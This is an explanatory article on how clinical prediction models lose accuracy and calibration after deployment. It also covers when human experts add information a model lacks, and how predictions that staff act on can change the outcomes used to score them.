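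Changes in test ordering over time affect a model in the same way as the difference between hospitals in the blood-culture example. Once every emergency patient gets a lactate test, having had one no longer indicates that a doctor was worried.

Data can also arrive too late for a live model to use. Researchers usually build and test models on an archive, where a blood-pressure reading appears at the time a nurse took it, even if the nurse typed it in hours later. A live model can use only what is in the record when it runs. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of this on a University of Michigan model that predicts infection with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.778 on archived data from 2019–20 and 0.767 when it ran live on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021, a difference that could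 be due to chance. Its Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1) worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, more than chance would explain.

To find the cause, Ötles and colleagues separated the effect of the live data feed from the effect of the passing year. Most of the gap came from the feed, which is surprising because the year fell in the middle of a pandemic. Some of what looks like decay may therefore be present on a model's first day.

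### Calibration slope and intercept

In several of these cases the ranking survived and the predicted risks did not. Two numbers describe how the risks have gone wrong. Researchers take the model's predictions and the actual outcomes and fit this formula:

log-odds of the outcome = α + β × log-odds of the prediction

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The calibration intercept is α and the calibration slope is β. If the predictions are right, α is 0 and β is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious.

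Suppose the fit gives a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. A prediction of 80% has log-odds of 1.386, and 0.71 × 1.386 − 0.36 = 0.624, which corresponds to a probability of 65%. A prediction of 5% has log-odds of −2.944, which becomes −2.451, or 8%. So the model overstates risks above about 22% and understates those below it. The order of the patients is unchanged, and so is the AUROC. But a hospital that wants an alert at a true risk of 10% would now need to set the threshold at 7%. If it left the threshold at 10%, it would miss patients with predictions between 7% and 10%, whose true risk is above 10%.

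Papers use "intercept" for two different quantities, and the worked example is valid only when α and β come from the same fit. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* fits them together. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* sets out a second formula, in which β is fixed at 1 and α measures only whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. Under that definition, an intercept of −0.36 means that the predictions are too high on average. Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on calibration, also treat the intercept as the overall measure.

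The gradual loss of calibration is called calibration drift. The best-known early study of it is Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built seven models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested each on the following nine years. The AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models overpredicted kidney injury, largely because it became rarer, falling from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%. The overprediction grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. The study covers only one condition in one hospital system, but it is evidence against the idea that more complex models lose calibration faster.

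### Four systems at one organisation

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July, is the most detailed recent account. It follows four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or thresholds in that time. System A predicted which ward patients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in specialist clinics, and System D used CT and MR scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days.

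| System | AUROC: validation | First 6 months | Later | Slope: validation | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Every system got worse on both measures. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration declined before the AUROC did. This is clear for Systems A and B, whose calibration slopes had dropped well below their validation values within six months, while their AUROCs had barely changed. It is less clear for System C, where both early changes were small. It doesn't fit System D, which lost 0.03 of AUROC in the first six months and had the largest loss by the end.

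Part of the first drop may have come from the move to live use, as in Michigan, so the second drop, from the first six months to the later period, is the better measure of ageing. That drop was 0.03 for System A, 0.04 for B and D, and 0.01 for C.

Kopanitsa then looked for what changed along with the calibration slope. In all four systems, the slope was lower in periods when more of the model's inputs were missing. In A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. Late data was also associated with a lower slope in every system except C. Changes in patient demographics had almost no association with the slope in any system, and changes in how common the outcome was had a modest association in A and B. A hospital that watched only for changes in its patients could therefore have missed the decline.

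These are only associations, though, and the evidence for them is limited. Monthly figures give each system at most 24 data points, and two measures that both worsen over two years will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. The pooled analysis partly addresses this by adjusting for time. The study has a single author, covers one organisation and anonymises the systems, so outsiders can't check its results against another hospital that uses the same products. It also excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted, so its results describe only models left unchanged. Kopanitsa says the rates of decline shouldn't be taken as universal.

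System A ended with a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36, the numbers in the worked example, but the paper doesn't state which definition of the intercept it uses. If the slope and intercept were fitted together, System A understated the risk of anyone it scored below 22%. That was probably most patients, since only about 9% of its predictions preceded a transfer to intensive care. If the intercept was instead estimated with the slope fixed at 1, System A overstated risk on average. The difference matters to a ward because understating risk means missed patients, while overstating it means needless alarms.

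### Waiting for the outcomes

Calculating an AUROC or a calibration slope requires known outcomes, and the delay in getting them varied widely in Kopanitsa's systems. Transfers to intensive care appeared in the records within one to three days, sepsis diagnoses within three days to two weeks, and System D's outcomes within one to four weeks. Confirmed diagnoses for System C took two to eight weeks.

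The hospital also has to collect enough cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. System D made 68,000 predictions over its whole observation period, and about 12% of them preceded a bad outcome, or roughly 340 to 450 a month. At that rate, collecting 200 would take two or three weeks, plus the wait for the last labels. A small hospital, or a model for a rare condition, might need a year, by which time the calibration could have changed again.

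Missing and late inputs are visible the same day. They can prompt someone to check the model's accuracy, but they can't show whether it has fallen, or by how much.

### The COVID-19 shock

Conditions can also change suddenly, leaving little time to respond, as they did in spring 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model at hospitals in four health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan had switched the alerts off by the end of April, after nurses complained that there were too many.

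Part of the rise came from a change in the patients rather than a fault in the model. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, and those who remained were sicker. But the fall in patient numbers can't explain all of the rise. Even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts among 6,634 patients would make a rate of 14%. Daily alerts actually rose to 1,363, and the additional 410 must reflect patients who were more ill than before, false alarms, or both.

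Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so the alerts may have been as reliable as before, though this model was not very reliable to begin with. The researchers point out that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched, and that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

### Models that held up

Two German hospitals had no such surge. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, which predicted sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at each hospital. The models were trained on older records and run on later ones up to 2021. No AUROC changed significantly from one year to another. At the community hospital in Nürtingen, the AUROC for kidney injury was 0.905 in 2018 and 0.907 in 2021. At the heart and diabetes centre in Bad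 Oeynhausen, the AUROC for sepsis rose from 0.974 in 2019 to 0.984 in 2021.

The alerts at Nürtingen were less steady. The share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2% over the four years, while the share who had sepsis was 1.7% at both the beginning and the end. The extra alerts were therefore nearly all false. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. They found no significant change in net benefit, which weighs cases caught against false alarms, at the thresholds they considered relevant.

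This is decent evidence that decay isn't inevitable, though it has limitations. Several authors work for Dedalus, a health-software company that develops such models. They tested the models on past records, not live, and scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record is complete and prediction is easiest. Late data, which reduced accuracy in Michigan, couldn't affect that test.

A model can remain accurate on one measure while becoming less accurate on another, as forecasts of hospital admissions show. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on two years of emergency arrivals at a hospital in Perth, Australia, and ran it unchanged on the next six. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in its training period. But the hospital would plan beds by adding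 up the predicted risks of everyone who had arrived, and the average error in that sum rose from almost nothing to 7.4 beds a day. With about 208 arrivals a day, that equals an error of 3.6 percentage points in every patient's risk. The worst quarter coincided with Western Australia's first big COVID-19 wave, in early 2022. Retraining every six months cut the error to 4.0 beds a day.

A similar model for a children's emergency department deteriorated more. According to *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. In 2024, a version retrained weekly had an AUROC of 0.838 and a bed error of 1.8.

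More durable models can also be less accurate. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a model trained only on the most recent year of data lost 11.5% of its performance within two years when tested at Duke, and one trained to resist drift lost 2.6%. A third, more conservative method lost 1.8% in eight years, but it started with lower performance, and its AUROC in its weakest year, 0.731, was the lowest of the three.

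A language model's score can rise or fall on later material. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, sorted test questions by the year of their source and gave them to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On later material, both versions did worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites, and better at answering questions about the news. The news questions stop in 2020, long before these models existed, so a changing score needn't mean that a model's knowledge is out of date. The questions may have become easier. Whether scores are rising or falling, a recent test result is a better guide than an old one. Across 19 open models and 12 sets of questions, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all past years did.

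*High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found some degradation over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields, but warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will get worse. The true share for medicine is unknown because most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*.

### What happened to the clinicians

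These studies tracked only the AI's accuracy. Neither Kopanitsa nor Cabanillas Silva and colleagues tested any clinicians. Williams and colleagues write that models like theirs often predict admissions better than emergency doctors and nurses do, but they didn't ask the staff in Perth for predictions in 2018 or in 2023. The evidence that models decay is good, but it is unknown whether any of these models had a lead over people or lost it.

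The causes of decay suggest when clinicians will lose accuracy along with the model. A change in billing codes should not affect a doctor at the bedside, so any accuracy the model loses reduces its advantage by the same amount. The same is true when a nurse's observation hasn't reached the record, since the nurse already knows it. A late laboratory result affects both the model and the doctor, though the doctor can call the laboratory. Better surgery or a new disease could affect either the model or clinicians more. In early 2020 clinicians had no experience of COVID-19, and until they learned, they may have lost as much accuracy as the models did.

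Only the Scottish mammography study could follow both the AI and the radiologists through the software upgrade, because radiologists record a verdict on every image as part of their job. Ward doctors don't normally write down how likely a patient is to need intensive care the next day, so researchers can't recover those predictions later unless someone asked for them at the time.

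## New factors that the model has no variable for

A model trained on records from before 2020 had no input for COVID-19, whereas doctors at least knew that the disease existed. Defenders of human judgement have long pointed to cases like this. The standard example comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared predictions made by experts with those made by simple formulas. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula this time, however good its record is.

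In a broken-leg case, a person can see a decisive fact that the model has no variable for. If such cases are common in a target setting, an AI advantage measured in the source setting may shrink or reverse. That depends on how well people recognise these cases, and the evidence suggests they do so less well than the broken-leg example implies.

### Why the variable is missing

Sometimes the factor is new to the world, like a new disease or a drug that regulators approved last month. More past data would not have helped the developers, because none of it includes the factor. People have no experience of it either, but they can reason from things that resemble it.

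Other factors are old but unrecorded. Emergency doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to judge the risk to a patient with bleeding in the gut. The score combines nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, but doesn't include the use of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that the electronic record may also omit these drugs, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

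A factor can also be recorded in the data but be too rare for a model to learn its effect. If one person in 1,000 has a broken leg, a sample of 500 people has a 61% chance of containing none. A sample of 5,000 would contain about five, and even if none of the five went to the cinema, the data would be compatible with a true attendance rate as high as 45% among people with broken legs. The observer doesn't need a sample, because he already knows that a broken leg makes it hard to get to the cinema.

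Unrecorded, rare and new factors all look like a concept shift in the target setting. Suppose that among people with a certain profile, 90% of those who can walk go to the cinema and nobody with a broken leg does. If 1% have broken legs, 89.1% of the group go. If an ice storm raises the share with broken legs to 20%, only 72% go, but the formula still predicts 89.1%. Once someone adds a variable for broken legs, this becomes an ordinary change in case mix, which reweighting can handle. Adding the variable may take only a new box on a form if the factor was unrecorded, or data from more hospitals if it was rare. If the factor is new, the variable can't be added until cases accumulate.

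### The reply from the clinical literature

Meehl accepted the broken-leg example, but he didn't think it justified trusting experts in general. His book drew on about 20 comparisons of experts and formulas. In one, a formula predicted psychiatric patients' responses to shock therapy markedly better than the psychiatric staff did, even though the staff had rated the outcomes at a meeting, which probably made their predictions look more accurate. The formula's inputs were the sort of vague impressions that the staff formed every day, so people had noticed the relevant facts, but the formula combined them better.

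*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, reported that formulas had equalled or beaten experts in virtually all of nearly 100 studies, and that giving the experts extra information often did not narrow the gap. Their explanation, which applies directly to broken legs, was that experts who are free to depart from a formula see exceptions too often, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. They thought experts who overrode formulas more sparingly might outperform them, but nobody had tested this properly.

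William Grove and colleagues compared formulas with human judgment in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and clearly worse in 8.

This is a strong result, but it concerns averages over whole sets of cases. If a set contains few broken legs, an expert who spots every one gains little and can easily lose more by treating ordinary cases as exceptions. When broken legs become common, the gains can outweigh the losses.

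### How many false exceptions cancel the gain

Suppose a model judges 1,000 yes-or-no cases. It is right in 90% of the 900 ordinary cases and 30% of the 100 that contain a new factor, so on its own it gets 810 + 30 = 840 right. A person then reverses its answer in 80 of the 100 cases with the new factor. The model was right in 24 of those 80 and wrong in 56, so the reversals add a net 32 correct answers.

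The same person will also see exceptions where there are none. Reversing the model's answer in an ordinary case lowers the chance of being right from 90% to 10%, a loss of 0.8 correct answers on average. Forty needless reversals, or 4.4% of the ordinary cases, would therefore cancel the gain of 32 correct answers.

More generally, let f be the share of cases with the new factor, h the share of those that the person reverses, q the model's accuracy on them and p its accuracy on ordinary cases. The person breaks even when the share of ordinary cases reversed is:

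f × h × (1 − 2q) ÷ [(1 − f) × (2p − 1)]

The table keeps everything as in the example except f. The last column assumes that the person needlessly reverses 5% of ordinary cases.

| Cases with the new factor | Correct answers gained | Break-even share of ordinary cases | Net effect per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 | 0.4% | −36.4 |
| 10% | 32 | 4.4% | −4.0 |
| 30% | 96 | 17.1% | +68.0 |

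This person, with the same skill and habits, does harm when the factor is rare and a great deal of good when it is common. So the findings in the clinical literature can be right about ordinary conditions without showing what would happen in a hospital that has just started seeing a new disease.

At the break-even point, 80 of the person's 120 reversals are in cases that really contain the new factor. With these accuracies, the factor must be present in two-thirds of the cases a person reverses just for them to match the model, however common the factor is. The person must also pick factors that matter enough. If a factor lowered the model's accuracy only from 90% to 60%, reversing every affected case would lower accuracy in those cases to 40%.

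The calculation treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that needless reversals fall randomly among ordinary cases. An expert who tended to reverse the model's mistakes would lose less, so it matters whether experts know anything that a model doesn't.

### Patients who look identical to the score

Comparing accuracy can't show whether an expert has information that a formula lacks. In a simplified version of an example from Alur and colleagues, an outcome is the sum of two numbers, where one is 10 or −10 and the other is 1 or −1. A formula uses only the large number as its prediction, so it is always off by 1. An expert uses both numbers but counts each as 1 or −1 according to its sign, so the expert is always off by 9. The expert is far less accurate, yet combining the two predictions gives the exact outcome, because the expert's prediction includes the small number, which the formula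 leaves out.

The researchers looked for this kind of hidden knowledge in the records of 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They treated the emergency doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and be readmitted within 30 days. They compared these decisions with rules that admit everyone above a certain Glasgow-Blatchford score.

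| Who decides | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule beats the physicians by 24 points, but few hospitals would want to use it because they would send home 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome. Admitting patients with scores above 2 is a more credible alternative to the physicians' judgment, with nearly the same sensitivity and much higher specificity.

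Alur and colleagues tested whether physicians knew anything relevant beyond the nine inputs to the score. They paired patients with identical inputs, then randomly swapped the physicians' decisions within pairs. If the physicians had no additional relevant knowledge, a swap would be as likely to remove errors as to add them. Among 1,000 pairs, a swap would have made the decisions worse in 42, better in 2, and no different in the rest. Chance would produce a result like that less than once in 1,000 tries.

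The evidence that physicians knew something is therefore very strong, but the measured benefit is small. If they had guessed in those 44 pairs, they would have made about 44 errors instead of 4, a difference of 40 among 2,000 patients, or 2 percentage points. They may have known more than this suggests, because they admitted nearly everyone, and a pair in which both patients were admitted provides no evidence of what they knew. They may also have known less, since being in hospital could itself make urgent treatment more likely. Alur and colleagues argue that this second problem is limited, because a specialist usually decides on the treatment, not the emergency doctor.

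An algorithm with only those nine inputs could not capture everything the physicians knew, even if it made better decisions overall. Adding the patient's list of medicines might let it capture much of what they knew.

### X-rays on which eight algorithms agree

No two X-rays are identical, so matching pairs doesn't work for images. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead look for groups of cases that a class of models can't tell apart. Within such a group, the covariance between the true outcome and the output of any model in the class is close to zero. If an expert's opinion still varies with the outcome there, the expert adds information that those models don't.

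They applied this to three radiologists and eight leading algorithms from a public competition, using 500 chest X-rays. The reference standard was the majority vote of five other radiologists. For atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, the radiologists and the algorithms were about equally good overall. But for 148 patients, 29.6% of the total, all eight algorithms diagnosed atelectasis. The percentages in the table imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. The last column is calculated from these counts.

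| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct answers out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight algorithms | 100% | 0% | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these patients. That is true on their metric, a correlation that is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer. On accuracy, two radiologists each got one more patient right than the algorithms did, and the third got nine fewer right. Radiologist 1 disagreed with the algorithms on 35 patients, being right about 18 and wrong about 17.

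The radiologists' opinions were still informative. When Radiologist 1 saw a collapsed lung, 79% of the patients had one, and when Radiologist 1 did not, 49% did. Using those two figures as predicted risks, instead of 72% for everyone, would improve the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.187, though this slightly overstates the gain because the two figures come from the same patients. Some of the gain may also reflect habits that radiologists share, since other radiologists supplied the answers counted as correct.

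The algorithms had the same images as the radiologists, so this wasn't strictly a broken-leg case. A second experiment in the paper comes closer. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of the photographs, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. Yet among photographs that the model scored alike, people's guesses still helped predict which groups had succeeded. Presumably they had noticed something that the 33 features left out, or combined the features in ways the model could not.

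### Knowledge that changes no decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that audits like these measure the wrong thing. A hospital doesn't only want to know whether a radiologist's opinion changes the estimated risk. It wants to know whether the opinion changes what should be done. They prove, with a computer-checked proof, that the value of consulting a person is:

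average of (reward from the best action, given the person's opinion − reward from the model's action, given the same opinion)

If the best action is the model's own whatever the person says, every term is zero.

If missing a collapsed lung is as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold for acting is a risk of 50%. A "no" from Radiologist 1 lowers the risk from 72% to 49%, which changes the decision, but the gain is tiny because 49% is so close to the threshold. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 17%. A "no" would then leave the risk far above the threshold, so consulting Radiologist 1 about these patients would have no benefit.

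Shah and colleagues tested the argument on chest X-rays from the same collection, using one image model and 25 combinations of five radiologists and five conditions. Within each combination, they checked whether the radiologist's opinion was worth most for the decision in the cases where it improved the prediction most. It tended to be when misses and false alarms were equally bad, with an average correlation of 0.48. When misses were five times as bad as false alarms, the average correlation was −0.05. When false alarms were five times as bad as misses, the radiologist's opinion had any value for decisions in only 7 of the 25 combinations. Of the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the opinion had no value for the decision in 97.4%.

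That last figure assumes a preference few doctors have, which is to miss five cases rather than raise one false alarm. When misses were treated as five times as bad as false alarms, which is more typical of diagnosis, the figure was 28.3%, so consulting a radiologist still had some value in most of the cases with the sharpest disagreement.

The objection is correct, and anyone deciding which cases a person should check ought to consider it. It is less useful for new factors, because the method uses past cases to estimate how far a reader's opinion should move the risk. It can't estimate the value of noticing something that hasn't happened yet. The audits by Alur and colleagues have a similar limitation. The 2024 paper states that its framework doesn't extend to settings where the distribution of cases changes over time, which is when new factors matter most.

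### Child-welfare workers with faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied people who could see a model's answer and override it, which none of these experiments did. It drew on an accidental fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. The tool has given them risk scores from 1 to 20 since August 2016. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, the fault fed zeros into the model in place of some families' real histories, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. The researchers later calculated what those scores should have been.

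Workers used the tool. They investigated 58% of the cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation before the county introduced it, and 71% afterwards. But they also used their own judgment. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Their extra concern seems to have been justified, because the social workers who visited the investigated families offered services to more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

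The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen flagged as mandatory, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern for overestimates. Perhaps workers find it easier to justify an unnecessary visit than a missed case of abuse.

This is encouraging evidence about human oversight, but the workers were catching errors in how the model processed old facts, not errors caused by new factors. They had the correct family histories in another part of the computer system, they could listen to the caller, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. A worker who started after 2016 and had always had a score to look at might catch fewer errors.

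The study also doesn't show whether the workers' good overrides made up for their bad ones. It evaluates most decisions using the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction, and the county learns much less about families it doesn't visit. Workers may have been right to override some correct scores because of something the caller said. To count needless overrides, researchers would need to know what happened in every case, including those in which nobody acted.

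### When the model can read about the broken leg

A language model can take account of the broken leg that Meehl's formula had no variable for, because it accepts any fact that someone can put into words. It was also trained on a great deal of text about broken legs, so it doesn't need examples of cinema-goers who had one. This removes much of the human advantage on factors that are recorded but too rare for an ordinary model to learn from. A language model can also use facts that have no variable of their own but appear in free text, such as a nurse's note that a patient "takes warfarin". A user can even describe a new disease to the model, which can then reason from similar diseases, as a doctor would.

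Alur and colleagues prove that their method also works when the expert supplies free-form notes instead of a yes or no. If a prediction made from the notes is well calibrated and varies enough with the outcome, it will have a lower squared error than any of the other models within a group of patients whom those models can't tell apart. The theorem doesn't show that notes contain enough information to make such a prediction, and a prediction that is well calibrated at one hospital may not be at another.

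Someone also has to record a fact before the model can use it. In the Boston emergency-room study, the language model and the physicians read the same text, so neither could use anything that the staff had seen but left out. If a doctor thinks to ask about blood thinners and types in the answer, the model's accuracy depends partly on the doctor's question, much as a sepsis model's accuracy can depend partly on a doctor's order for a blood culture. If a hospital kept the model but had fewer people asking questions, the model would be working from poorer notes than those in the study that persuaded the hospital to buy it.

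The break-even applies to language models too. A medical note is full of details that might look decisive but usually aren't, such as a recent trip or an unusual job. A model that changed its answer for each of them would make the same mistake as the experts whom Dawes, Faust and Meehl described. Its ability to explain why a man with a broken leg will stay at home doesn't show how rarely it mistakes ordinary cases for exceptions. Researchers could measure this by giving it a mix of ordinary and exceptional cases, all with full notes, and counting both kinds of reversal. They could also repeat the test on bleeding patients with a language model instead of physicians, pairing patients with identical scores and swapping the model's answers.

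When a factor is really new, text can describe it and what it resembles, but not how often it changes the outcome. In the first weeks of a new disease, nobody knows that frequency, so nobody has written it down. Doctors and language models both have to guess how far to depart from the usual prediction, and neither can be calibrated until enough patients have recovered or died.

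## Predictions that change what they predict

Waiting for outcomes to check a model is also a problem if hospital staff have acted on its predictions. If they treat a patient because of a prediction and the treatment changes the outcome, the hospital then scores the prediction against the changed outcome.

### A useful model that looks wrong

Suppose a model correctly estimates that, under a hospital's usual care, 100 patients have a 40% risk of a complication and another 900 have a 5% risk. The hospital then gives the 100 high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk.

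| | Nobody acts on the flags | Flagged patients get the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Complications among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 31% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The drug prevents 20 complications, and all three measures of accuracy get worse. The model predicted 40 complications among the flagged patients and 20 occurred, so it seems to overstate their risk by a factor of two. Someone who saw only these figures might switch the model off, and patients would again have those 20 complications. Epidemic forecasts can also become less accurate because people act on them. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that leads to drastic public health measures against the spread of a disease.

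The comparison with doctors is misleading too. A doctor who knows that a flagged patient is taking the drug will correctly put the risk at 20%, while the model still puts it at 40%. The doctor now looks better calibrated, but the doctor is estimating the risk with the drug, while the model is estimating the risk without it.

A hospital can avoid this by hiding the scores from staff during the test, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's second sepsis model. Such a test measures how accurate the model is when staff aren't using its scores.

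### Predictions that make themselves true

When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, doctors may reserve it for patients with good prospects. A pessimistic prediction can then bring about the outcome it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It uses the growth rate of each tumour to predict whether the patient will live another six months, and treats only those with better chances. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse chances, so they lose the treatment. But their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so it would have helped them.

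As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 25 without it. The new policy causes 15 more deaths within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

Whether a change in AUROC is good news therefore depends on whom the hospital treats and what it did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities:

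| Treatment now goes to | Treatment used to go to | If the AUROC rises, the model is | If it falls, the model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good prospects | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good prospects | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

This table applies only when the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Most hospitals will have treated some patients and not others, so they can't get the answer directly from it. But the underlying problem can arise under ordinary conditions. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also suggest that poor results like those of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan might come from a helpful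 model. That is possible, but the model's dependence on doctors' orders is a better-supported explanation.

Their result on calibration is more surprising. Suppose a model is calibrated on past data and is still calibrated after doctors have based treatment on it. Then either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients to whom the treatment makes no difference. For treatment decisions, such a model is useless. So some of the calibration drift that hospitals observe could be a sign of success. If ward staff respond to a warning and prevent a transfer to intensive care, the model that issued the warning will seem to have overstated the risk. (The theorem doesn't cover predictions that staff use for other purposes, such as planning beds.)

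Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend judging a model by what happens to patients. They prefer a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and others don't, and researchers compare the average outcomes of the two groups' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after caregivers get the model provides weaker evidence, because other things will also have changed.

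### Accuracy before and after deployment

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of such feedback. Machine learning normally assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, they come from D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the model in use. If ℓ is a measure of error, the error of a deployed model is:

performative risk of θ = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

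A validation study before deployment measures the error of θ on cases from D(θ₀), where θ₀ is whatever the hospital was using until then. This equals the error after deployment, on cases from D(θ), only by luck or if the model changes nothing relevant. A larger validation study doesn't help, because it only estimates the error on D(θ₀) more precisely.

When a model no longer fits the outcomes, the usual response is to retrain it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use would produce the same model. In the drug example, suppose the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15%. After a year, it retrains the model. The model has no input for the drug, and it now predicts a 20% risk for the flagged patients. Because 20% is still above the threshold, they continue to get the drug, their risk stays at 20%, and further retraining produces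 the same model.

If the hospital's threshold for treatment is 30%, the model's predictions never settle. The retrained model predicts a 20% risk, so the patients stop getting the drug and their risk returns to 40%. The next version flags them again, and the cycle repeats.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. The 30% threshold breaks the second condition, because lowering a prediction from 31% to 29% takes away the drug. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that keep learning from new data will reach stability however the data respond. Stability in this wider sense can involve choosing at random from a mixture of models, as *Stabilizing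 Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes. In the drug example, the hospital could alternate at random between a model that predicts just over 30% and one that predicts just under. Half of the patients would get the drug, the average risk would be 30%, and both models would fit the combined data, but the other half of the patients would go without a drug that works.

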